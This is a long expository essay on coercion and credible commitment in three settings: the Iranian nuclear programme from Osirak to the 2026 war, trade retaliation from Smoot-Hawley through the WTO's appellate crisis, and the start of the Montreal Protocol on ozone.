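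Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that Israel's raid on Osirak forced Iraqi scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was badly run, but it brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon within a decade. Other scholars add that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried. If they are right, the raid led Iraq to replace a fairly visible danger with a hidden one.

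Nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor, and he may have wanted a bomb all along. But it was the 1991 war and the inspections that followed, not the raid, that ended the Iraqi programme. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can also give the attacker a false sense of security.

### Stuxnet

Iran's programme was harder to destroy than a single reactor. Its main plant, at Natanz, enriched uranium, which means raising the share of U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235. Most power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent.

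Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists traced it to the American and Israeli governments, neither of which has formally admitted responsibility. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They suspected the worm because the losses were unusually large, although centrifuges of that type often broke anyway.

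Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". In a February 2011 update, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the same three analysts called the effect significant, saying that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges. But in a draft of the update, quoted by CBS News, they found that Stuxnet had not even delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Both findings could easily be true, because Iran had more centrifuges than it was using well. Some American officials claimed a delay of eighteen months to two years, which outside experts doubted. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

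### Sanctions, and a better offer

The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium, and it imposed sanctions that December when Iran refused. It tightened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. According to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, American sanctions went much further because they also penalised foreign companies that did business with Iran. NIAC is an Iranian-American group that campaigns for diplomacy and against broad sanctions. In July 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013, its currency lost more than half its value, and its economy shrank.

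In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from the sanctions. That November his government signed an interim deal that froze most of the programme while the two sides negotiated a full one.

The timing suggests that sanctions worked, but the United States had also improved its offer. In secret talks in Oman in March 2013, before Rouhani's election, American diplomats indicated that they might accept some enrichment in Iran. Iran had endured years of sanctions without giving up enrichment, so sanctions alone would probably not have produced a deal. But Iran probably would not have accepted such tight limits if its economy had been healthy.

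### What Iran gave up in 2015

Iran signed the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It set four main limits on enrichment.

| | Before | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment level | 20 percent, until the interim deal | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
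| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | yes | none | 15 years |

The enrichment level matters because most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235. If none of those seven are lost, about 190 atoms remain when the uranium reaches 3.67 percent, 35 at 20 percent, about 12 at 60 percent, and about 8 at 90 percent. A country that holds uranium at 60 percent therefore has very little enrichment left to do to reach 90 percent.

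Together the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Nuclear experts use this term for the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a narrower meaning than breakout has in the general model of restraint. Building a usable weapon would take longer. If Iran had started making weapons-grade uranium and inspectors had noticed after one month, other governments would have had about eleven months to respond instead of one or two. The deal also blocked the plutonium route to a bomb by requiring Iran to fill the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.

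Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) got daily access to the enrichment plants. They would monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium mills for 25, so Iran could not easily supply a secret plant with material or machines. If they suspected activity at an undeclared site, Iran could dispute their access for up to 24 days before it had to let them in. Critics objected that 24 days was enough to clear out a laboratory. The deal's defenders answered correctly that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to clean up, but work on other bomb parts may involve no uranium.

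Western governments also worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new UN sanctions. The negotiators addressed this with a procedure known as snapback. Any of the other governments in the deal could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto a resolution to do so, so any one of them could restore the sanctions without a Council vote in favour. The procedure would lapse in October 2025.

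Snapback gave Iran no protection if the United States broke its word. The deal allowed Iran to stop complying if sanctions came back, but gave it no way to impose a comparable penalty.

### The withdrawal

Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage. The main sanctions ended in January 2016. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the central limits. Twice in 2016 it slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and then sent the surplus abroad.

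Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. A few days earlier, Israel had revealed detailed Iranian records of weapons research from before 2004, which its agents had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran. The records were good evidence that Iran had lied about its past and wanted to preserve the option of a bomb, but they did not show that it was breaking the deal.

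The other members tried to save the agreement, but most of their companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market. Iran kept complying for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level, then dropped the other limits in stages. In November 2020 a leading Iranian nuclear scientist was killed, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and less access for inspectors.

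Sabotage at Natanz had also resumed. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new workshop for assembling centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, and another attack followed in April 2021. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent for the first time. By early 2023, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at about twelve days.

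### Two wars

Oman mediated five rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States in the spring of 2025. The two sides disagreed mainly over Trump's demand that Iran give up enrichment. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes stopped most enrichment, and Trump said they had "obliterated" the key sites. But nobody outside Iran could account for the uranium it had already enriched, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

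In August Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure, a few weeks before they would have lost the right to use it. The UN sanctions returned in late September, over Russian and Chinese objections. Snapback got around the veto as intended, but it did not get the inspectors back in. Iran had agreed in Cairo that month on a way to resume inspections, but it abandoned the arrangement when the sanctions returned.

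Talks resumed in Oman in February 2026, while an American fleet gathered nearby. Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative* reported that Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, in exchange for sanctions relief and recognition of its right to enrich. After a round in Geneva on 26 February, the Omani mediator reported "significant progress in the negotiation" and said technical talks would be held the following week. But Iranian state television said that Iran would keep enriching uranium and would not send any abroad (KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026)).

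Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and American bases and shut the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. A ceasefire began in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war and gave themselves until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). They missed the deadline, and by then the ceasefire had broken down. In early December the strait was still largely closed, the American navy was blockading Iranian ports, and the two sides were not negotiating directly.

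### What inspectors can still see

Since June 2025, Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including its nuclear power station at Bushehr, but not into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Bushehr was the only site they visited in September 2026 (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The IAEA says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use.

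Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Radio Farda (2025) reported that this would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors think much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan, but they can't check. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA reported on 13 November that vehicles were regularly moving around the tunnel entrance, and asked for access as soon as possible. The agency also wants to know about a new enrichment plant in the Isfahan complex. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked.

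The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and they can veto any new penalty. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already requires Iran to give inspectors access, but Iran now expects something in return for it.

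### Did the pressure work?

Iran has no nuclear weapon, as far as outsiders know, more than twenty years after the world learned about Natanz. It is fair to give pressure some of the credit. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted an organised weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. Sanctions then helped bring about the 2015 deal, which limited enrichment more than Stuxnet had. The concessions Iran considered in February 2026 suggest that military threats also had some effect.

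The case against pressure rests largely on what Iran did after each attack. It rebuilt Natanz with better centrifuges, raised its enrichment level after the killing and sabotage of 2020 and 2021, and shut inspectors out after the strikes of 2025. Some of this was retaliation, and some was probably bargaining, since a larger stockpile gave Iran more to trade. Attacks that set back the machines also tended to leave outsiders facing a more advanced programme or knowing less about it.

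Attacks can't explain all of Iran's secrecy. Iran hid Natanz until 2002 and was secretly building Fordow before Stuxnet did any damage. A government might build underground because it expects to be bombed or because it wants a bomb. It is also hard to say whether the sabotage or the American withdrawal from the deal mattered more. Iran mostly kept within the deal's limits while it was getting sanctions relief, and enriched uranium to 60 percent after it had lost that relief and suffered several attacks.

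Sanctions deserve more credit for the deal than sabotage does. They were useful leverage because the United States could offer to lift them, whereas it could not offer to undo the damage from sabotage. Sabotage could only delay the programme, and its value depended on what diplomats did with the extra time. They eventually used the time after Stuxnet to reach an agreement, but another war began eight months after the June 2025 strikes.

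### Promising to stop

To get a lasting settlement, the stronger side has to convince the target that complying will end the threats. This is hard because the target gives up something that would take years to rebuild, while the stronger side only pauses the use of its power and can resume it later, when the target is weaker. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

More pressure can make this worse. Suppose compliance is worth 6 to the target if the stronger side keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't, while defiance is worth 2. The target should comply if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the promise will hold. Harsher threats might reduce the value of defiance to 1, which lowers the required chance to one in six. But if the same threats convince the target that the chance has fallen from 40 percent to 10 percent, it will defy the harsh policy even though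 it would have complied with the mild one.

Iran has had several reasons to doubt American promises. In March 2015, before the deal was finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it, and the next president did. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that his successors would not leave again, which he had no power to give. In 2025 and 2026, Iran was attacked during negotiations. At the Oman talks in February 2026, which the head of American forces in the Middle East attended, the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that any dialogue required "refraining from threats and pressure" (KIOS's *U.S. holds indirect talks with Iran, with a U.S. military commander present* (2026)).

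Khamenei had already seen a warning in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow him. Khamenei said publicly that year that Gaddafi had been foolish to hand over his equipment.

Iran also has trouble making credible promises. Its scientists would still know how to build centrifuges after a deal, and its record of concealment gives others reason to suspect that it has more to hide. Inspections can help with Iran's side of the problem because inspectors can count centrifuges, but they can't check whether a future US president will order an air strike.

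A target can protect itself by keeping the means to restart its programme. Under the 2015 deal, Iran kept some centrifuges running and others in storage, which let it respond when the United States left. The prospect of that response did not deter Trump from leaving, because he expected sanctions to win him a better deal. Keeping more centrifuges would have protected Iran better but shortened the breakout time that the deal was meant to lengthen.

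It is especially hard for a government to commit to ending covert sabotage. A government that denies an attack can't openly promise to stop such attacks, and if something explodes after a settlement, the target may not know whether it was an accident, a betrayal or the work of a third country. Israel never joined the 2015 deal and was not bound by it. However, the United States has some influence over Israel. CBS News' *Live Updates* cites an Associated Press report from early December 2026 that Benjamin Netanyahu had been a "step away" from ordering new strikes but held off for lack of American support. Netanyahu's office denied it.

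Iran now asks for guarantees against further attacks. These appear to be among its seven conditions for ending the conflict, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pezeshkian Wants a "Peaceful Solution"* (2026), although Iran has not published the full list. On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. The next day Araghchi said Iran was still willing to negotiate if it could be confident the United States was serious.

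## Trade: from unilateral retaliation to binding dispute settlement

Like the sanctions on Iran, tariffs are leverage that a government can give up in a deal. Governments have spent most of a century negotiating rules on when they may use tariffs against one another. In 1995 they set up the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels could rule against any member and let the winner retaliate. Many governments accepted this system partly to stop the United States from retaliating on its own judgement. In 2019 the United States disabled the WTO's appeals court.

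### Why a large country might want a tariff

A tariff is a tax on imports. A country that charges one mostly hurts itself, because its own people pay more. But a large country may buy so much of a product that foreign sellers lower their price to keep its business, and so bear part of the tax.

Suppose a large country imports 100 units of something at $10 each, makes none of its own, and introduces a 10 percent tariff. Foreign sellers cut their price to $9.60 and the tariff adds 96 cents, so buyers pay $10.56 and buy only 90 units. The government collects about $86. Buyers lose about $53, because they pay more for what they still buy and go without the rest. The country as a whole gains $33, while foreign sellers lose $38.

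If two such countries sell each other similar amounts, each can gain or lose as follows, compared with free trade.

| | B charges no tariff | B charges a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| A charges no tariff | A 0, B 0 | A −$38, B +$33 |
| A charges a tariff | A +$33, B −$38 | A −$5, B −$5 |

A is $33 better off with a tariff whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore charge one and end up $5 worse off than under free trade, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A small country doesn't have this incentive, because foreign sellers would not lower their prices for it.

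Bagwell and Staiger's (2000) research review, *GATT-Think*, argues that the main postwar trade agreement makes sense as a way out of this dilemma, provided the theory also allows for domestic politics. That condition matters because several studies of the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 found that American buyers, rather than foreign sellers, paid nearly all of the cost. But a government that mainly wants to protect factories at home and open markets abroad faces much the same dilemma, even if its tariffs make the country poorer.

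Threats to retaliate are also more credible in trade than in a nuclear standoff. In the table, B cuts its loss from $38 to $5 by answering A's tariff with its own, whereas a government that answers a nuclear attack recovers nothing. A government can match a tariff to the harm it has suffered, aim it at exporters with political influence, and remove it later. Tariff cheating is also usually easy to detect, because customs officers have to tell importers what they owe, though subsidies and health rules are harder to judge.

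A tariff that is easy to remove may still stay for decades. In the early 1960s the European Economic Community raised its barriers to American chicken. A panel put a value on the lost exports, and the United States raised tariffs on light trucks, brandy, potato starch and dextrin to match that value. Sixty years later it still charges 25 percent on light trucks, as Vidigal (2025) points out in *Not So Member-driven After All*. American truck makers have little reason to want that tariff removed.

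### The trade war of 1930

The Smoot-Hawley Act of June 1930 raised American tariffs on hundreds of farm and factory goods. Other governments protested, and many then raised their own tariffs. The Depression was shrinking trade everywhere, so the effect of retaliation is hard to isolate. In *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, Mitchener, O'Rourke and Wandschneider (2022) used quarterly figures on trade between pairs of countries, covering 99 countries, to estimate it. They found that American exports to countries that retaliated fell by 28 to 32 percent. In an earlier version of the study, they also reported a fall of 15 to 22 percent in exports to countries that protested.

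Many of the retaliating governments had promised to charge all their trading partners the same tariff, so they could not openly single out the United States. But they hit the most important American exports to their markets especially hard, possibly by raising tariffs on goods that came mainly from the United States.

Mitchener and colleagues calculate that the trade war also reduced the retaliators' gains from trade by roughly 8 to 16 percent, while its effects on American gains were very small and mixed. This suggests that retaliation recovers less in practice than in the table. It does not prove that the retaliators were wrong to retaliate, since the American tariff would have hurt them anyway.

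Retaliation did not lead Congress to repeal the tariff. In 1934, after American exports had lost about two-thirds of their value and the Democrats had taken power, Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad, without a vote on each agreement. The United States had signed agreements with about twenty countries by 1940. American exporters had previously had little reason to lobby about import taxes, but now they gained foreign customers when those taxes fell.

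### Rulings that the loser could block

In 1947, 23 governments combined such bargains in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Each accepted ceilings on its tariffs and agreed that any cut it gave one member would apply to all. The governments meant the agreement to be temporary, but their plan for a permanent organisation failed when the United States did not ratify it.

A member could take a complaint to the other members, who came to rely on small panels of neutral diplomats for rulings. The members could also authorise the complainant to withdraw some of its own tariff concessions. Clair Wilcox, who had chaired the negotiations, wrote in 1949 that the drafters saw this as restoring a balance, although he expected it to work as a penalty.

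GATT members authorised retaliation only once. The United States was restricting dairy imports from the Netherlands and other countries, and had ignored a finding against it. In 1952 the Dutch asked to limit imports of American wheat flour to 57,000 tons for a year. A working party set the limit at 60,000 tons, but according to Vidigal the Dutch never applied it.

Under GATT, every decision required consensus, so the losing government could block the ruling against it. The system still worked fairly well. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 1999) counts about 115 disputes in the 1980s and estimates that GATT dealt successfully with more than 80 percent of them. Governments usually felt pressure to comply even with rulings they had blocked. Hudec, a lawyer who served on several GATT panels, attributes this to the political will of the larger governments, which wanted rules partly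 to help them resist their own industries' demands for protection.

The United States was one of the less compliant members. Using Hudec's data, Elsig and Eckhardt (2015) calculate in *The Creation of the Multilateral Trade Court* that in the 1980s it complied with 60 percent of the rulings against it, compared with 92 percent for the European Community.

By the end of 1990, governments had agreed that the losing side would not be able to veto rulings under the planned new system. They then used their existing veto much more often. Of the last 29 panel rulings issued between 1990 and 1995, losing governments blocked twelve, including six of the last nine. Hudec suggests that governments no longer had to worry about damaging the system with a veto, because it was about to be replaced. The numbers are small, but they fit how players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma should behave when they know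 the last round is near.

### Section 301

The United States could also enforce its trade rights through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against foreign practices it considers unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. Usually an American company filed a petition, and the United States Trade Representative, the president's chief trade official, negotiated with the foreign government. If the talks failed, the United States could impose tariffs without GATT approval. In April 1987, for example, Ronald Reagan put tariffs of 100 percent on about $300 million of Japanese goods in a dispute over semiconductors.

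Congress strengthened the law in 1988 by adding a procedure known as Super 301, which required officials to identify the countries with the worst trade barriers and press them to change.

The most thorough study of such cases, *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (Elliott and Bayard, 1994), covers those concluded between 1975 and 1993. Elliott and Bayard counted a case as a success if the United States at least partly achieved its negotiating aims, and found that about half of 72 cases succeeded. Elliott and Richardson later added fifteen cases and graded them all from government records, press reports and interviews (*Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, 1997).

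| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 |
| Agreement never carried out, or later reversed | 30 |
| Agreement on some of the issues | 34 |
| Substantial agreement on all the issues | 11 |

On this count the United States succeeded in 45 of 87 cases, or 52 percent. It did better against countries that depended heavily on selling to Americans. It succeeded in 20 of 27 disputes about tariffs and quotas on goods, but in only 25 of 60 disputes about other matters such as subsidies, regulation and patents. Public threats, including published lists of goods that the United States might tax, made no measurable difference. Elliott and Richardson think the threats may only have stiffened resistance.

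These figures leave out governments that quietly changed a policy for fear of a case, and cases nobody brought because they looked hopeless. According to the study, it is hard to say whether the true success rate was higher or lower. Successful negotiations also did not always increase trade much. The original study found that most cases produced no large gains for American exporters, but they set off no major trade wars either.

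American threats could still benefit other countries, because most of the concessions applied to all of the target's trading partners. Sykes (1992) sets out this argument and an obvious reply, that the United States could have offered its own concessions instead.

### Did the threat produce the new rules?

Hudec argues that American retaliation led to binding dispute settlement, and the timing supports him. In December 1988, two years into a new round of trade talks, governments made it easier to get a panel but kept the losing side's power to veto a ruling. They thought it unproductive to force rulings on governments that were not ready to accept them. Other members then called a special meeting to demand that the United States stop retaliating on its own. American officials replied that GATT procedures were too slow and weak to protect American trade. The other governments offered to strengthen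 the procedures if the United States stopped its unilateral retaliation. Less than twelve months after the December decision, governments had agreed on the basic elements of a system without the veto.

The timing complicates this account, because governments already knew about the stronger American law, which dates from August 1988, when they chose to keep the veto. The law seems to have frightened them more once the United States began to use it, naming Japan, Brazil and India as its first targets under Super 301 in May 1989.

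Hudec also warns that many of his judgements have no documents to support them and rest on his experience and private conversations with officials. Elsig and Eckhardt interviewed negotiators and put more weight on what governments had learned from their own cases. The United States had won 94 percent of the rulings on complaints it brought in the 1980s, so its negotiators expected to do well without vetoes. The European Community had lost nearly every case in which it was the defendant, and its negotiators at first resisted giving up the veto. Elsig and Eckhardt credit disputes during the talks with changing their minds.

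The two explanations are compatible. Elsig and Eckhardt accept that the 1988 law softened opposition to stronger rules, and a European negotiator told them the law "became an obsession with people". Statements by Andrew Stoler, the main American negotiator, support both explanations. According to Vidigal, Stoler agreed that stopping American unilateralism was a major aim of all the other governments. In *The WTO dispute settlement process* (2004), Stoler traces the negotiators' objectives to their unhappy experience with GATT disputes.

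The threat probably explains why other governments gave up the veto when they did, but experience better explains some of what they created in its place, especially the Appellate Body, a standing court of appeal. Canada proposed it, and the Community came to support it. The United States had not been pressing for such a court but accepted it because, like nearly everyone else, it expected appeals to be rare.

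Of the historical cases, this comes closest to what supporters of interim deterrence have in mind. The United States made threats that worried other governments, and they accepted binding rules in return for its promise to stop. It helped that the United States also wanted the rules. The US International Trade Administration notes that Congress had made a more effective dispute settlement system a main US aim in the talks. A country that wanted only to keep its freedom to retaliate would have had less reason to accept the rules.

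Hudec was not confident that the bargain would last. He thought governments had chosen to risk a legal failure some years away rather than face an almost certain breakdown soon, and he saw no sign that they had become more willing to obey. The American promise was also weaker than it looked. The United States accepted a legal obligation not to retaliate alone, but kept Section 301. American officials even suggested that the obligation only conceded that such retaliation would be illegal.

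The European Community tested this promise by filing a complaint against Section 301 itself. In its report, *United States* (22 December 1999), the WTO panel found that the law's wording seemed to violate WTO rules because it let officials condemn another member before a WTO case had finished. The panel let the law stand because the American government had formally undertaken not to use it that way, but added that its finding would no longer hold if a later government dropped that undertaking.

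### From complaint to retaliation

Under the 1995 rules, a member with a complaint must first ask for talks. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can demand a panel. The loser can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. Members must then adopt the final ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply. If it doesn't, the winner can suspend trade concessions "equivalent" to the harm it is suffering, and arbitrators settle any disagreement over the amount.

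A dispute over meat labels shows how this worked. From 2009 the United States required shops to label beef and pork with where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered. American meat companies therefore had to keep foreign and domestic animals apart, and many found it cheaper to buy fewer foreign ones.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2008 | Canada and Mexico ask for talks |
| November 2011 | A panel rules against the United States |
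| June 2012 | The Appellate Body also rules against it |
| May 2013 | The time to comply runs out, and the United States issues more detailed labels |
| May 2015 | The Appellate Body finds that the new labels break the rules too |
| 7 December 2015 | Arbitrators set the amount of retaliation |
| 18 December 2015 | A new American law ends the requirement for beef and pork |

Canada asked to retaliate against just over C$3 billion of trade a year, and the arbitrators allowed C$1.05 billion. Mexico asked for US$713 million and was allowed US$228 million. The arbitrators counted lost export revenue but not the lower prices that farmers were getting at home. Canada had already published a list of American products it might tax, from wine to mattresses, which gave their makers a reason to lobby for repeal.

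Canada and Mexico never had to impose the tariffs. The threat of them was probably not the only reason for repeal, since the House of Representatives had voted for it in June, soon after the last ruling. But the Senate acted only when retaliation was imminent. By then the United States had kept its labels for nearly seven years, and it owed no compensation for that period. If Canadian farmers' losses each year matched the arbitrators' annual estimate, they would have totaled about C$7 billion.

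Vidigal traces this forward-looking approach to GATT practice in the 1950s, when panels focused on getting governments to change their policies. The approach makes losing a case easier for governments to accept, but it does little to deter a breach that a government needs for only a few years. In the earlier model of restraint, the United States received the payoff for cheating throughout the case, and the penalty would have cancelled only the gains after the case ended.

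Governments at first used the new procedure more than they had used GATT's. Hudec counted 98 cases in its first three years and four months, nearly 30 a year, compared with about 16 a year in GATT's last years. Part of the increase came from new obligations on services and patents. American officials kept using Section 301, but now mostly to bring complaints to the WTO and follow up on its rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade* (2009) notes that WTO rulings have no direct effect in American law. Only Congress or the executive can change the offending measure, so American compliance remained a political decision.

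### How the appeals court stopped working

The Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. All WTO members had to agree on every appointment, so any one of them could block a judge, even though it could no longer block a ruling on its own.

American officials came to believe the judges were exceeding their powers. They objected to rulings that restricted American duties on cheap imports, to missed deadlines, and to the way the Appellate Body treated its decisions as binding precedents. Some of these complaints had merit, and the rules plainly set deadlines. Barack Obama's administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016. From 2017 Donald Trump's administration blocked every appointment, and late in 2019 it turned down a compromise that addressed many of its objections. On 10 December that year two of the last three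 judges finished their terms, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear new cases.

A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges, so the ruling never takes effect. This gives the loser back the veto it had under GATT, and governments have used it in more than twenty cases. But the habits that made the GATT system work despite the veto have not returned.

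The Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, listed several ways around the American block, including arbitration. In 2020, the European Union, China and other members agreed to use an existing WTO clause to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The arrangement has produced few decisions. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. The United States has not joined, so countries in dispute with it cannot use the arrangement.

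### Tariffs without the WTO

Trump had meanwhile revived Section 301. According to the Cato Institute (2022), an American think tank that favours free trade, he began using it against China in 2017, mainly over alleged abuses of intellectual property. The United States put tariffs on billions of dollars of Chinese goods, China retaliated, and the United States added more. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled that the American tariffs broke the rules. The United States appealed to the empty court the following month. Joe Biden kept most of the tariffs and continued to block appointments to the court.

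In 2025 Trump went much further. Using a 1977 law on economic emergencies, he first imposed tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April announced tariffs on nearly every country. China retaliated, and both sides raised their tariffs above 100 percent before moving towards a truce that also involved chips and rare earths. Few other governments resisted much. The European Union prepared retaliation but suspended it, and accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs in March and dropped most of them in September.

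On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the WTO had been unable to stop, ruling by six votes to three that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs. The case was about the powers of Congress and the president, and American promises to other countries played no part in the decision. Within days, Trump replaced some of the lost tariffs under a law that allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days, unless Congress extends them. His trade representative also opened new investigations under Section 301, which has neither limit.

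WTO reform has made little progress. In 2022 its members promised to have a fully working dispute system by 2024, but they missed that deadline. In December 2025 the United States told them that GATT's founding rule of equal treatment for all members no longer suited the times. Trade ministers met in Cameroon in March 2026 but did not revive the Appellate Body.

### When the strongest member loses interest

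In the tariff game, the two countries bought equal amounts from each other. Suppose instead that B buys only a quarter as much from A as A buys from B, so B's tariff does a quarter of the damage. If both charge tariffs, A gains $33 and loses about $9, which leaves it about $24 better off than under free trade. B ends up about $30 worse off. A is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because it prefers the trade war to the agreement.

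B could change this with help from other countries. If A taxed only B's goods, and three other countries of B's size joined B in retaliating, A would lose $38 and gain $33. But WTO rules let only the injured complainant retaliate, and only in proportion to its own harm. That keeps disputes small, which is usually an advantage, but it leaves a weak country to face a strong one largely alone. In 2025 the United States taxed imports from nearly every country, so most governments had reason to retaliate together, but they mostly negotiated separately, each hoping for a better rate than its neighbours.

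The real United States probably gains less from its tariffs than A does, because American buyers have borne much of the cost. A government can still prefer tariffs if it values the revenue, the protected industries or the leverage. American opinion had also turned against the system as China grew. Officials of both parties came to believe that WTO rules did too little about Chinese subsidies and state-owned companies while limiting how the United States could respond.

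The rest of the WTO system has held up better than its court. WTO economists estimated in 2025 that about 72 percent of world goods trade still followed the organization's basic tariff terms, down from about 80 percent. Most governments still charge one another the tariffs they agreed to, although the United States no longer does. This fits Hudec's view that political will matters more than binding procedure. It also suggests that many members had come to want low tariffs for their own reasons and did not need American threats or a court to keep them.

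## The ozone treaty: trade bans that made joining worthwhile

Under WTO rules, an injured country retaliates largely alone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, instead committed all its members to stop trading in those chemicals with any country that stayed outside. Members seldom had to carry out this threat because it gave outsiders a reason to join, and every country has since done so.

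### An industry expecting rules

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. When negotiators met in Montreal two years later, nobody had yet proved that CFCs were to blame.

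The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while most European governments had done much less. American producers expected more rules at home and did not want to be the only ones facing them, so in 1986 they began to support international limits. Early in 1987, senators introduced bills that would have cut American use sharply and restricted imports from countries without similar controls. The bills did not pass, and it is hard to know how seriously other governments took them. But foreign exporters could see that they might lose American customers even without a treaty.

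### The terms

American negotiators had first asked for an eventual cut of 95 percent, the European Community preferred a cap, and they settled on a 50 percent cut. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its own factories and buying CFCs abroad. Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay compliance by ten years.

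The protocol would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Enough countries had ratified it by the start of 1989.

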